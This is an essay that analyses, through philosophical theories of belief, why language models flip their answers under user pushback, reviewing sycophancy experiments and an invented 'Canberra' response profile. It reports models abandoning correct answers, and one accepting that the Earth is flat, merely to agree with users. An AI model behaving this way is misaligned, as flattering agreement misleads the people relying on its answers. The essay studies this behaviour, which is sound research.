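# What a language model believes when it flips its answer: dispositional, representational and interpretationist accounts

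## Answer flipping and the question of what a model believes

An answer flip occurs when a language model affirms a claim, then denies it or affirms a rival claim after the user objects without offering new evidence. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers Canberra. The user insists that it is Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. The user then asks the same question in a new conversation, and the model answers Canberra again.

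What does the model believe about the capital of Australia? Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true, such as that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Philosophers of mind have three leading theories of what this attitude consists in, and for most people and most capitals the theories agree. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital says so when asked and plans trips accordingly. Presumably something in that person's head stores the fact, and other people predict the person best by ascribing the belief. In a model that flips its answer, some of these conditions may hold without the others.

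Models sometimes flip their answers even on questions about capital cities. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) describes conversations in which models first rejected the claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, then accepted it after the user argued that the user and the model were friends and that friends trust each other. Some newer models held out longer, though not in every case. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed their answers 4–11% of the time after a bare "Are you sure?" and 15–34% of the time after a false assertion.

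A response profile with invented numbers makes the Canberra case specific enough to argue about. The last number is much worse than the rates just mentioned.

| Situation (invented figures) | Replies that treat Canberra as the capital, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| New conversation, plain question | 98 |
| New conversation, travel plan that depends on which city is the capital | 95 |
| The model has answered Canberra; the user asks "Are you sure?" | 80 |
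| The model has answered Canberra; the user asserts that it is Sydney | 25 |

### What happens in a conversation

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them. Training sets the weights, which then ordinarily stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The system draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Because this process, called sampling, is random, the model can give different answers to the same question, which is why the profile contains frequencies.

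The conversation is simply the text so far. When the user insists on Sydney, nothing happens to the weights. The model receives a longer text, which now includes the objection, and computes how to continue it. A new conversation begins with a text that contains no objection. (Some chat products save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones. The Canberra case supposes that nothing of the kind occurs.)

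Little besides the text carries over even from one turn to the next. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a guessing game in which a model was asked to choose a target secretly and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. The model's implicit choice shifted as the game went on. A human player can remember the choice, but a model that has not written it down has little to go on except the questions and answers already in the transcript.

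If a model agrees with a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then answers Canberra in a new conversation, the return to Canberra does not show that the agreement was insincere. When an employee agrees with the boss that the capital is Sydney and tells a colleague the next morning that it is Canberra, the colleague may fairly conclude that the agreement was for show. But the model's second conversation starts from the same weights and the same text as the first, so it would return to Canberra whether or not the agreement was at all sincere.

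After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers usually train a model further on people's judgements of its replies, which makes the kinds of reply people prefer more likely. People often prefer agreement, and Sokol and colleagues, summarising earlier research, give this as the likely source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy can occur without flipping. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes tests that put the user's error into the question itself, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding "I think the answer is London". A model that answers London is sycophantic but has not flipped, because it gave no earlier answer.

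### Telling a flip from noise and from learning

A changed answer may be mere random variation. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, reports asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model of early 2025, which element stands two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Sometimes the answer was right and sometimes wrong, with no pushback from anybody. (Pushback is any challenge by a user to an answer.)

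Chance could explain only a small part of the Canberra profile. If the reply to the pushback were only a fresh draw at the original odds, about 2 in 100 replies would abandon Canberra. Instead, 20 do so after "Are you sure?" and 75 after the assertion of Sydney. Differences that large are very unlikely to arise by chance in batches of a hundred. But two batches drawn at identical odds would fairly often differ by as much as the 98 plain answers and 95 travel plans do, so that gap is too weak to support a theory.

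A change of answer may also be a reasonable revision. If the user produced a recent act of parliament moving the seat of government, it would be unreasonable for the model to keep answering Canberra. Sokol and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting their challenges to social pressure and general scepticism, with no counterevidence about the particular claim.

The line is not perfectly clean, because a person's word is itself evidence of a sort. Most people learned their capitals by being told. So it is worth asking how strong the user's word would have to be. Suppose that the model's credence in Canberra, its degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, starts at 0.98, and that Sydney is the only rival. The odds on Canberra are then 49 to 1. A credence of 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating credences on evidence,

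new odds = old odds × (probability of the remark if Canberra is the capital ÷ probability of the remark if Sydney is).

To move the odds on Canberra from 49 to 1/3, the user's remark must be 147 times as likely if Sydney is the capital as it is if Canberra is. The actual ratio is far lower, because naming Sydney is one of the most common mistakes people make about Australia. For "Are you sure?", the fall from 0.98 to 0.80 takes the odds from 49 to 4, so the question would have to be about twelve times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. That ratio is less absurd, but still high for a three-word question that does not mention a city.

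The calculation treats answer frequencies as credences, which they may well not be, and it shows how far the change exceeds what the evidence supports only if they are read that way. It also doesn't imply that deference is always a fault. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* sets a milder standard, which is that a model should not, on average, defer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low, however deferential it is overall. A model could meet that standard and still give up the answer "Canberra" far too easily.

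### Three theories and the evidence each counts

On a dispositional account, to believe a claim is to be disposed to act, reason and (on some versions) feel as someone who believes it would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) lists typical dispositions: to assent to the claim, to be surprised if it turns out false, to accept what follows from it, and to rely on it when carrying out plans. The evidence for a belief is therefore the pattern of responses across many situations, and every disposition counts.

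On a representational account, to believe a claim is to have an internal state with that content which plays the role of belief in guiding thought and action. A stored "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is not enough by itself; the system must be apt to use it in inference and in working out what to do. Here the decisive evidence lies inside the model, and the profile is at best a clue to it. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, for instance, look for belief-like states by means of probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's internal activations. (Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text.)

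On an interpretationist account, a system has the beliefs ascribed to it by the interpretation that best makes sense of its behaviour as rational. Interpretationists use the same data as dispositionalists, but they ascribe beliefs and desires together and judge the combination by how simply and accurately it predicts what the system does. For example, the model might believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia and want to please the user, or it might want to tell the truth and believe whatever it was last told. These interpretations make different predictions about what the model will do if the user requests a travel plan just after the apology.

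*AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders the theories by how much they demand of a believer's internal structure, with the dispositional and interpretationist accounts at the lenient end and the representational account at the strict end. Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. But Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for reading beliefs from a model's internals are too fragile to deliver the results researchers want, and that work on those internals should start from behaviour.

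### The possible verdicts

Five answers to the question about Canberra are worth keeping on the table.

- The model believes throughout that the capital is Canberra. When it agrees to Sydney, it says something that it does not believe.
- It changes its mind. It believes Canberra at first and Sydney after the pushback, and the next conversation begins with Canberra again.
- It believes neither. Perhaps language models have no beliefs, or perhaps they have some but this one is too unstable to qualify.
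- It is in between: it is not quite right to say that the model believes Canberra, and not quite right to say that it does not.
- It believes different things in different contexts: Canberra in the neutral conversation and Sydney in the one with the insistent user, with no further answer about what it believes overall.

The first three give the model a determinate belief state, so there is a plain answer to whether it believes the claim (at each moment, in the case of a change of mind). The last two give no plain yes or no, but for different reasons. An in-between belief falls partly short of what belief requires, whereas a context-relative belief may be entirely clear once the context is fixed.

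The fifth verdict also raises the question of what holds the belief. Wilder, in a post on the psychology of language models, asks whether it is the base model, the model together with a particular prompt, or the model together with an entire conversation history. If it is the last, the two Canberra conversations involve two believers, and their disagreement is no odder than one between two people.

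The difference between the first verdict and the second matters to anyone testing a model for lies. To lie is, roughly, to state what one believes to be false, so the tester must know what the model believes when it makes the statement. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that many tests establish a model's belief in one context and assume that it keeps the belief in another. If the new context has changed the belief, a tester who relies on that assumption will mark an honest statement as deceptive. In the Canberra example, the apology is insincere under the first verdict but an honest error under the second.

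### Belief, or something thinner

Some readers will object to any talk of what a model believes. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. The warning is fair, and it also applies to "apologises" and "agrees". Here, those two words need only mean that the model produced an apology or a statement of agreement.

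We can ask whether a model that flips its answer has a belief in the full sense that applies to people, or a thinner, belief-like state. Philosophers have proposed several versions of the thinner state. Schwitzgebel's belief* drops any requirement of conscious experience. Chalmers's quasi-belief, from *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, requires only that a system's behaviour be interpretable as that of a believer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. None of these proposals removes the difficulty. If a model answers "Canberra" 98 times in 100, but only 25 times in 100 under pressure, attributing a stable belief-like state to it is as hard as attributing a belief, because the problem is the instability of its answers, whether or not it is conscious.

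Most of the argument is therefore the same for both. It differs for someone who holds that belief requires consciousness, or a body, and that language models lack it. That person can reach the third verdict without looking at the profile, and would reach it even for a model that never gave up the answer "Canberra" under any pressure.

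## Experiments on how models answer under pushback

The Canberra profile is invented, but researchers have been measuring real flips since at least 2023. In nearly all their experiments, a model answers a question, receives a scripted message challenging its answer, and answers again. The researchers then count how often a right answer has become wrong and, in the more careful studies, how often a wrong one has become right.

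*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) challenged the answers of five models and traced sycophancy partly to human judgements that reward agreement. *Are You Sure? Challenging LLMs Leads to Performance Drops in the FlipFlop Experiment* (Laban et al., 2023) tried five kinds of challenge on ten models and found that even a simple "Are you sure?" changed answers and lowered accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) reports that chat models in earlier studies dropped 10 to 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording. This wide range needs to be explained before it can support any view about belief, and the work from 2026 explains much of it.

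### Deciding whether an answer has flipped

Part of the spread comes from grading. Suppose the right answer is Mars and the model replies, "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus". A program that searches the reply for the word "Mars" will mark it correct. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, replaced this kind of search with a second language model instructed to grade the reply's final answer. The measured rate of giving way rose by about 18 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other.

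Errors also occur in the other direction. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, scored answers by matching them against lists of accepted names. In one test, 15 right answers appeared to become wrong just after the user supplied the right answer, and Tran attributes at least 80% of such cases to the matching method. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found in pilot runs that a program meant to extract the chosen letter from a multiple-choice reply often picked up options the model had only mentioned while reasoning.

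Some replies mix correction with affirmation, so a grader who must choose between "held" and "gave way" cannot record both. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models replied when users asked for sources or search terms in messages that contained a false statement. The models mixed correction with affirmation in 29.4% of replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1% of its replies.

### Flip rates in small and older models

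Aamir and Bin Adil tested two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on trivia questions. (The last number in such names is the model's size in billions of weights.) After the model answered, the user simply expressed doubt, claimed to be an expert, got upset, or said that everyone else disagreed. None of the messages suggested another answer. Qwen changed a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%. Llama also withdrew a right answer without offering another in 8.2% of cases, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. When the first answer was wrong, Qwen switched to the right one only 12.5% of the time after the same messages, and Llama 14.0%.

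Qwen flipped its answer most often under bare doubt, 49.7% of the time, compared with 37.7% when the user was upset. Llama showed the reverse order, flipping 52.4% of the time when the user was upset and 37.8% under bare doubt. So no single ranking of pressures holds, even among models of this size.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* used a much harder task. Six models, the newest from early 2025, had to judge whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated. Without pushback, their accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 73.5%; guessing would give 50%. The user then asserted the opposite of whatever the model had said, so the assertion was true whenever the model had been wrong. On average, the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 19.4% of all trials and from a wrong answer to a right one in 6.1%.

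On a question with two possible answers, these figures imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but the paper reports a fall of 6.3. Despite the title, the models only received further messages; they used no tools and carried out no larger task. Many of the first answers must also have been close to guesses, and reversing a near-guess when contradicted is much weaker evidence about what a model believes than abandoning an answer like Canberra would be.

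### Current models

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Their method handles random variation better than most. For every conversation in which the user challenged the model's answer, they ran a copy without the challenge, and they counted only the difference between the two flip rates as the effect of the challenge. For their main results, models judged whether the narrator's action in each of 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable, so the results measure how often the challenge changed the models' answers, not whether those answers were correct.

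Some of the challenges stated the opposite verdict, while others disputed the model's answer without stating one. How easily a model gave way to the first kind barely predicted how easily it gave way to the second. The average correlation between the two rankings of models was −0.01.

| Model | Added flips when the user states the opposite verdict fairly confidently (percentage points) | Added flips when the user mildly disputes the answer (percentage points) |
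|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Neither kind of challenge shifted Opus 5's verdicts, even on stories where its own verdicts varied. None of the four models in the table flips reliably overall, but Sonnet 5 came close on the ten stories where its verdicts were most evenly split. On those stories, a stated opinion added 91.7 points. Huang and Zhang also tested models on arithmetic problems, which have right answers. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any working.

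Recent small open models still often give in under sustained pressure. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings, then sent up to four messages pressing a particular wrong answer. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 adopted the wrong answer on 89.7% of its questions, the 9-billion version on 55.4%, and the 3-billion version of Llama 3.2 on 95.8%. Each model had its own set of questions, but on the 78 that all three sizes of Qwen 3.5 could answer, the largest model's rate was still 44.9 percentage points lower than the smallest's.

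Developers' own figures give limited evidence about how models answer under pushback. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its tests) gives it a mean sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. Each mean comes from roughly 4,000 automated investigations. The system card defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a model could score well and still drop correct answers when a user objects, or score badly because it apologises profusely while keeping them.

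### The objection and the supplied answer

A user who says "No, it's Sydney" both objects and supplies an answer. Tran separated the two. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and Tran then continued each conversation in several ways.

| User's next message | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
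| Asks the model to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees with the model | 8 | 2 |
| Objects, naming no alternative | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer, without objecting | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| States the correct answer, without objecting | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 15 | 65 |

Tran concludes that answers change when the user supplies an answer and almost never change when the user only objects. This is roughly true when the model's first answer was wrong. A bare objection corrected 12 of 81 such answers, and supplying the correct answer corrected 57. It is far from true when the first answer was right, because a bare objection made the model abandon 71 of 119, nearly as many as supplying a wrong answer did. More accurately, an objection alone can make the model give up its answer, and a supplied answer largely determines what it says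 instead.

Even that doesn't explain the whole table. An objection combined with a wrong answer did less damage (30) than either did alone (71 and 77). If the objection weakened the model's answer and the wrong answer then replaced it, the combination should have done the most damage.

Supplying an answer also worked better than repeating the question in other models and with other questions. Phi-4 seems more discriminating than the other models. On the trivia questions, it switched to the correct answer 50 times when the user objected and supplied it, but gave up a right answer only 8 times when the user objected and supplied a wrong one. Phi-4 may have been checking suggestions against what it had learned, or its wrong answers may have been easier to change than its right ones.

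Some of a supplied answer's influence on a model has little to do with deference. In one part of their study, Yao and colleagues placed a sentence naming one option before a multiple-choice question and measured how far the model shifted towards that option. A sentence that only said the option was on the list had at least half the effect of one saying that a professor who specialises in the topic had chosen it.

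### Firmly and loosely held answers

If models flipped their answers in response to evidence, a firmly held answer should survive a weak objection more often than a loosely held one. Yao and colleagues tested this on 13 saved versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions came from successive stages of training, from base models, which have had only the initial training on text, to the released assistants.

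They measured firmness before any pushback, as the lead of the model's own answer over a particular rival:

lead = log(probability of the model's answer) − log(probability of the rival).

If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.98 and Sydney 0.02, Canberra's lead in log-odds is log 49, or about 3.9. The user's remark must shift the log-odds toward Sydney by more than that for Sydney to become the model's answer. Each model's correct answers were then sorted into fifths, from the smallest lead to the largest, and flip rates were compared within each fifth.

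After a bare objection, models were less likely to drop firmly held answers, but they still dropped some. The released models dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of the firmest fifth, depending on the model. Base models kept most of their answers and almost never dropped one from the firmest fifth. The tendency to retreat after a bare objection therefore seems to come from later training.

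When the user replied "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option, the later-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. In most of them, firmly held answers were now little or no safer than loosely held ones. OLMo-2 gave up all its firmest answers at every stage after the base model, and the released versions of Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave up nearly all of theirs. Qwen2.5 was the exception. It almost always gave up its loosest answers but gave up only about a quarter of its firmest. Yao and colleagues call the pattern in the other models compliance, because a response to evidence would depend on how firmly the model had held the answer. Their closing statement that models give up answers "at a rate unrelated to how firmly they hold it" is too broad, since it fits most of the models when the user names a wrong option but doesn't fit the results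 for the bare objection.

Huang and Zhang found similar partial protection in frontier models. Across the ten models in their main comparison, the effect of a fairly confident contrary opinion was 39.7 points larger on stories where a model's verdicts were divided than on stories where it gave the same verdict all 21 times. But even on stories where all 21 of Sonnet 5's verdicts agreed, a contrary opinion had an effect of 17.5 points. Lee similarly found that, on factual questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

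None of these measures necessarily measures credence. In the models Yao and colleagues studied, later training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger, but accuracy did not rise in proportion. A large lead may therefore reflect how a developer trained the model more than how strong the model's grounds are.

### Room to reconsider

Pushback sometimes helps, depending partly on how much the model may write before it answers again. Lee gave four open models multiple-choice questions and recorded the letter each model chose without any reasoning. The user then said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model wrote a reply of limited length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and Lee then recorded its final letter.

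With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers on a broad exam benchmark and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The larger Qwen3-8B lost 2.6 points of accuracy at the lower limit and gained 3.8 at the higher one. For OLMo-2, the only model from another family, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

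Lee derives a simple rule for when pushback pays. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers the model drops, and *c* the share of wrong answers it repairs, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

This is positive when *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the threshold is about 76%, and the model started at 66%, so pushback raised its accuracy. The rates that Aamir and Bin Adil report for their two small models give thresholds of about 23% and 25%. Those models answered roughly half of the trivia questions correctly before being challenged, so the same kind of challenge lost them many more correct answers than it gained.

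The corrected answers are evidence that a model that flips isn't always merely deferring to the user. The user gave Qwen3-4B no information, yet the model corrected 43% of its wrong answers after writing at length. But Lee did not include a condition in which the user neutrally invites the model to think again. The model wrote out its reasoning only for the second answer, so the improvement may be due more to the chance to reason than to the objection.

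In OLMo-2, a concession was a poor sign that the answer had changed. About 80% of its long replies opened with one, such as "You're right", but it dropped only 19.7% of its right answers. When Lee made it state a letter without writing a reply first, it never changed its answer. But Yao and colleagues also read a letter from the same released model after an almost identical challenge, and found that it gave up more than half of its loosely held answers. The two set-ups differ in small ways, such as the words that introduce the letter. If such details can make the difference between no flips and many, any single flip rate is weak evidence of what the model believes.

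### Claims that ought to be hard to give up

Sokol and colleagues wanted to know whether models have core beliefs, commitments that people tend to protect even when they cannot answer an argument against them. They chose four claims on which much else depends: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings took place, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. Their fifth claim, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, is less central.

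One study tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. Some challenges appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a model merely repeats its training data, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised its manner of arguing. In October, appeals to friendship and trust were enough to make all eight models give way. By February, some models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, withstood those appeals, but every model eventually gave way to the more philosophical challenges. When it gave way, no model took the obvious option of keeping the claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument.

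The result is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because the study counts suspending judgement as giving way. A model that declines to say whether the Earth is flat is scored the same as one that says it is, although only the second has adopted the false claim. The scoring also favours finding failures. Sokol and colleagues ran each dialogue five times and recorded a model as giving way at a particular turn if it did so in at least one run. If the runs were independent, a model with a 10% chance of giving way at that turn would be recorded as doing so about 41% of the time. The study therefore shows that models can give way in such conversations, but it doesn't estimate how often they do.

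The chart of results covers 20 turns and also marks any return, meaning a later turn at which the model affirmed the original claim in all five runs. Returns would show that a model can reverse its flip while the pressure continues. But the paper gives two incompatible descriptions of when a dialogue ends. According to the note to the chart, every dialogue continues for all 20 turns whatever the model answers, but according to the methods section, each run stops as soon as the model gives way, which would make a return impossible. The chart makes sense only if the dialogues continued, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the returns until the discrepancy is resolved.

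Sokol and colleagues did not test people on the same dialogues. They predict that people would concede the argument but keep the claim more often than models do, which seems plausible. However, some people might give up the claim after twenty turns just to end the conversation.

### What a theory of belief has to explain

The regularity of flips is less well measured than the number of published rates suggests. Most of these rates are calculated across questions. Tran, Lee, and Aamir and Bin Adil all had their models take the most probable continuation at every step instead of sampling, so each question produced one reply to each message. A flip rate of 42% therefore means that the model flipped on 42% of the questions, and it might flip on those same questions every time. The Canberra profile, by contrast, describes many replies to a single question. Huang and Zhang come closest to measuring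 such a profile because they replayed each item repeatedly, but they tested stated verdicts and not actions that depend on them, such as the travel plan. This gap in the evidence is awkward for a dispositional account.

We know more about what triggers a flip. A bare objection is often enough, and naming an alternative answer usually has a stronger effect. The relative strength of different pressures varies so much between models that a theory should explain the flips of a particular model rather than flips in general. The model's prior confidence also matters, and at least in the small open models it matters more after a bare objection than after a named alternative. Researchers have mostly measured this confidence as the probability the model assigns to a letter in a multiple-choice test.

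The experiments measure least well whether a flip spreads to later inferences. A model that has agreed that Australia's capital is Sydney may or may not also place the parliament there, or plan a visit to the parliament accordingly. In one suggestive example from Sokol and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, then described the horizon as the edge of a vast plain and the sun as a lamp crossing the ceiling of a great room. They point out that a system could produce the same description by reasoning from a supposition it doesn't accept. None of the experiments discussed here tests such inferences systematically, although both dispositional and representational accounts treat inference as central to belief.

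There is better evidence on whether a flip outlasts the conversation. Once a model had adopted a false answer, Dutta and colleagues saved the conversation and continued it in separate copies, so that one follow-up question could not affect another. They also asked the question in a new conversation. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly 8% of the time in the old conversation and 89% of the time in a new one. Qwen 3.5 4B answered correctly 97.5% of the time in a new conversation and 93% of the time in the old one, even though it had adopted the false answer there and all the pressure was still in the text.

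The wording of the final question also differed between the old and new conversations, which makes the results harder to compare. In a later test with identical wording, Llama answered 16 of 46 questions correctly after the full conversation and 42 of 46 after a neutral one. The same test found no statistically significant difference for Qwen or the DeepSeek models. Six larger models also showed little difference, and they usually dropped a false answer within the conversation in which they had adopted it. In 87 such cases, they answered correctly 79 times when asked again in the same conversation and 75 times when asked in a new one.

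## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists hold that a complete record of how a model would respond in every situation would settle what it believes, with no further fact inside the model left to discover. They disagree about whether the record must include conscious experience. On any version of the view, it is hard to tell what a model believes when the record contains answer flips.

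### From Ryle to Schwitzgebel

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave an early statement of the view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), using the example of believing that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this tells other people so and draws conclusions from it, but also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. Ryle's list includes "objecting to statements to the contrary", which a model that flips its answer fails to do.

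In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) developed the list into a theory. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it will, or probably will, enter a certain state when a certain condition holds. Salt is soluble because it tends to dissolve when someone puts it in water. A dispositional stereotype is a cluster of dispositions that people associate with a trait. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person includes getting angry at minor provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight, and to be hot-tempered is just to match that stereotype. Schwitzgebel claims that belief works the same way.

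The stereotype for a belief contains behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal dispositions. Suppose Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. His behavioural dispositions include saying so and going to the fridge when he wants a beer. His cognitive dispositions, which are dispositions to enter further mental states, include concluding that there is beer in the house. His phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, include feeling surprise if he opens the fridge and finds none.

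No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. The more of the stereotype a person matches, and the more central the matching parts, the more accurate it is to say that they have the belief. How close the match must be depends partly on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but is unsure who the Pilgrims were. If we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, we might say that she believes it. In another discussion we might not, although her state of mind is the same.

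In his more recent work Schwitzgebel calls this position superficialism, because what someone believes depends entirely on the "surface" of behaviour, experience and the thinking that connects them, not on brain states or low-level mental architecture. An alien with a very different internal structure could believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it recoiled from them, refused to buy them, thought less of people who wore them, and so on. So a superficialist cannot deny that a language model has beliefs merely because it is built differently from a person.

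### Systems that may have no experience

*AI Wellbeing* divides dispositional accounts of belief into narrow and wide versions. Wide versions, such as Schwitzgebel's, include phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have certain experiences. Narrow versions leave these out and may include cognitive dispositions, but only as dispositions that ultimately reduce to behavioural ones.

On Robert Stalnaker's narrow version, from 1984, to believe a claim is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that claim and one's other beliefs were true. A system with no conscious experience could meet this definition. But because the definition ties belief to desire, the model's apology to the insistent user is hard to interpret. If the model wants to please the user, agreeing that the capital is Sydney will serve that desire whichever city is the capital, so the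 agreement is almost no evidence of what the model believes. A travel plan is better evidence, because whether it works depends on where the capital is. Some narrow versions might also require bodily action in the world that people share. Schwitzgebel points out that a robot could then have beliefs but a purely text-based model could not.

On his own wide version, a system without experience is at best an in-between believer, because it matches one important part of the stereotype but misses another. So if language models have no experience, none of them fully counts as a believer on the wide version, however steady their answers are.

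*AI Wellbeing* argues against requiring experience for belief. If an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while we were still unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel includes experience for a practical reason, which is that people ascribe beliefs partly to keep track of what others privately think and feel. A friend who said one thing while inwardly thinking the opposite would be a poor example of someone who believes it. This reason is good for friends but weaker for a chatbot, whose users mostly want to know what it will say and do. For such purposes, Schwitzgebel himself proposes belief\*, which drops the requirement.

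### The five conditions for belief\*

Schwitzgebel gives five conditions under which a language model would believe\* a claim. The table sets them beside the invented Canberra profile.

| Condition | Canberra profile |
|---|---|
| The model consistently affirms the claim when asked directly | Met in new conversations (98 replies in 100) |
| It frequently affirms the claim, or writes things consistent with it, when the claim is relevant to something else it is writing | Met for the only such task in the profile, the travel plan (95 in 100) |
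| It rarely denies the claim, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from it | Met in new conversations, but not after the user asserts that the capital is Sydney |
| When the claim and its other beliefs\* plainly imply something that matters to what it will write, it commonly states the implication or enters a state that makes stating it more likely | The travel plan is some evidence for this; nothing in the profile tests it after a flip |
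| These dispositions are relatively stable unless new evidence against the claim appears | Depends on whether pushback is such evidence |

Whether a model meets the condition that it "rarely" denies the claim can depend on how its users behave. Suppose that one conversation in a hundred contains a user who insists on Sydney and that the rest contain only the plain question. If every reply that abandons Canberra counts as a denial, the model denies the claim in about 3% of conversations, which is rare enough. If half the conversations contain such a user, the same model denies it in nearly 39%. A glass is just as fragile in a careful household, where it is less likely to be dropped, so it makes more sense to judge each kind of situation separately. The model then fails the condition in conversations with an insistent user, and whether this failure matters depends on the requirement of stability.

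The requirement that dispositions be stable "unless new evidence" appears is too easy to satisfy if taken literally. A user's bare denial is usually some evidence, so a model that gave up every claim at the first contradiction would still meet the requirement. Schwitzgebel says that his conditions are imprecise and open to refinement. An obvious refinement is that the dispositions should change only about as much as the evidence warrants. The fall from 98 to 25 is far larger than the user's word can justify, so on this reading the fall is strong evidence against belief\*. The fall to 80 after "Are you sure?" is also excessive, but a model that keeps its answer four times in five might still count as relatively stable.

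An experimenter could check whether a particular model treats the user's word as evidence by varying who the user is. The user might be a geographer who lives in Canberra, or someone who has just got four other capitals wrong. A model responding to evidence should give way much more often to the geographer. If it gives way equally often to both, its flips do not fall under the evidence clause.

Stability is also different from confidence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the stability of a believed claim P by taking the other claims *x* that the model does not disbelieve:

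stability of P = the share of those claims *x* for which Pr(P given *x*) stays above the threshold for belief.

The paper applies this measure to twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using claims about city locations, medical uses of drugs and the meanings of words. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable claims shifted more, on average, under repeated challenge than more stable claims that the model held with the same probability. The measure relies on the model's internal representations, though, so a strict superficialist could use it to predict whether a claim will meet the fifth condition but could not count it as part of believing\* the claim.

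Schwitzgebel says that models of early 2025 generally failed the conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes eggs to waffles, and sometimes wouldn't choose unless pressed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began one reply to the question about manganese with iron and ended it with cobalt. Models were also too easily coaxed into saying something and then retracting it. But on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, he credits them with "excellent stability and use of inferential connections", which he thinks is probably enough for belief\*.

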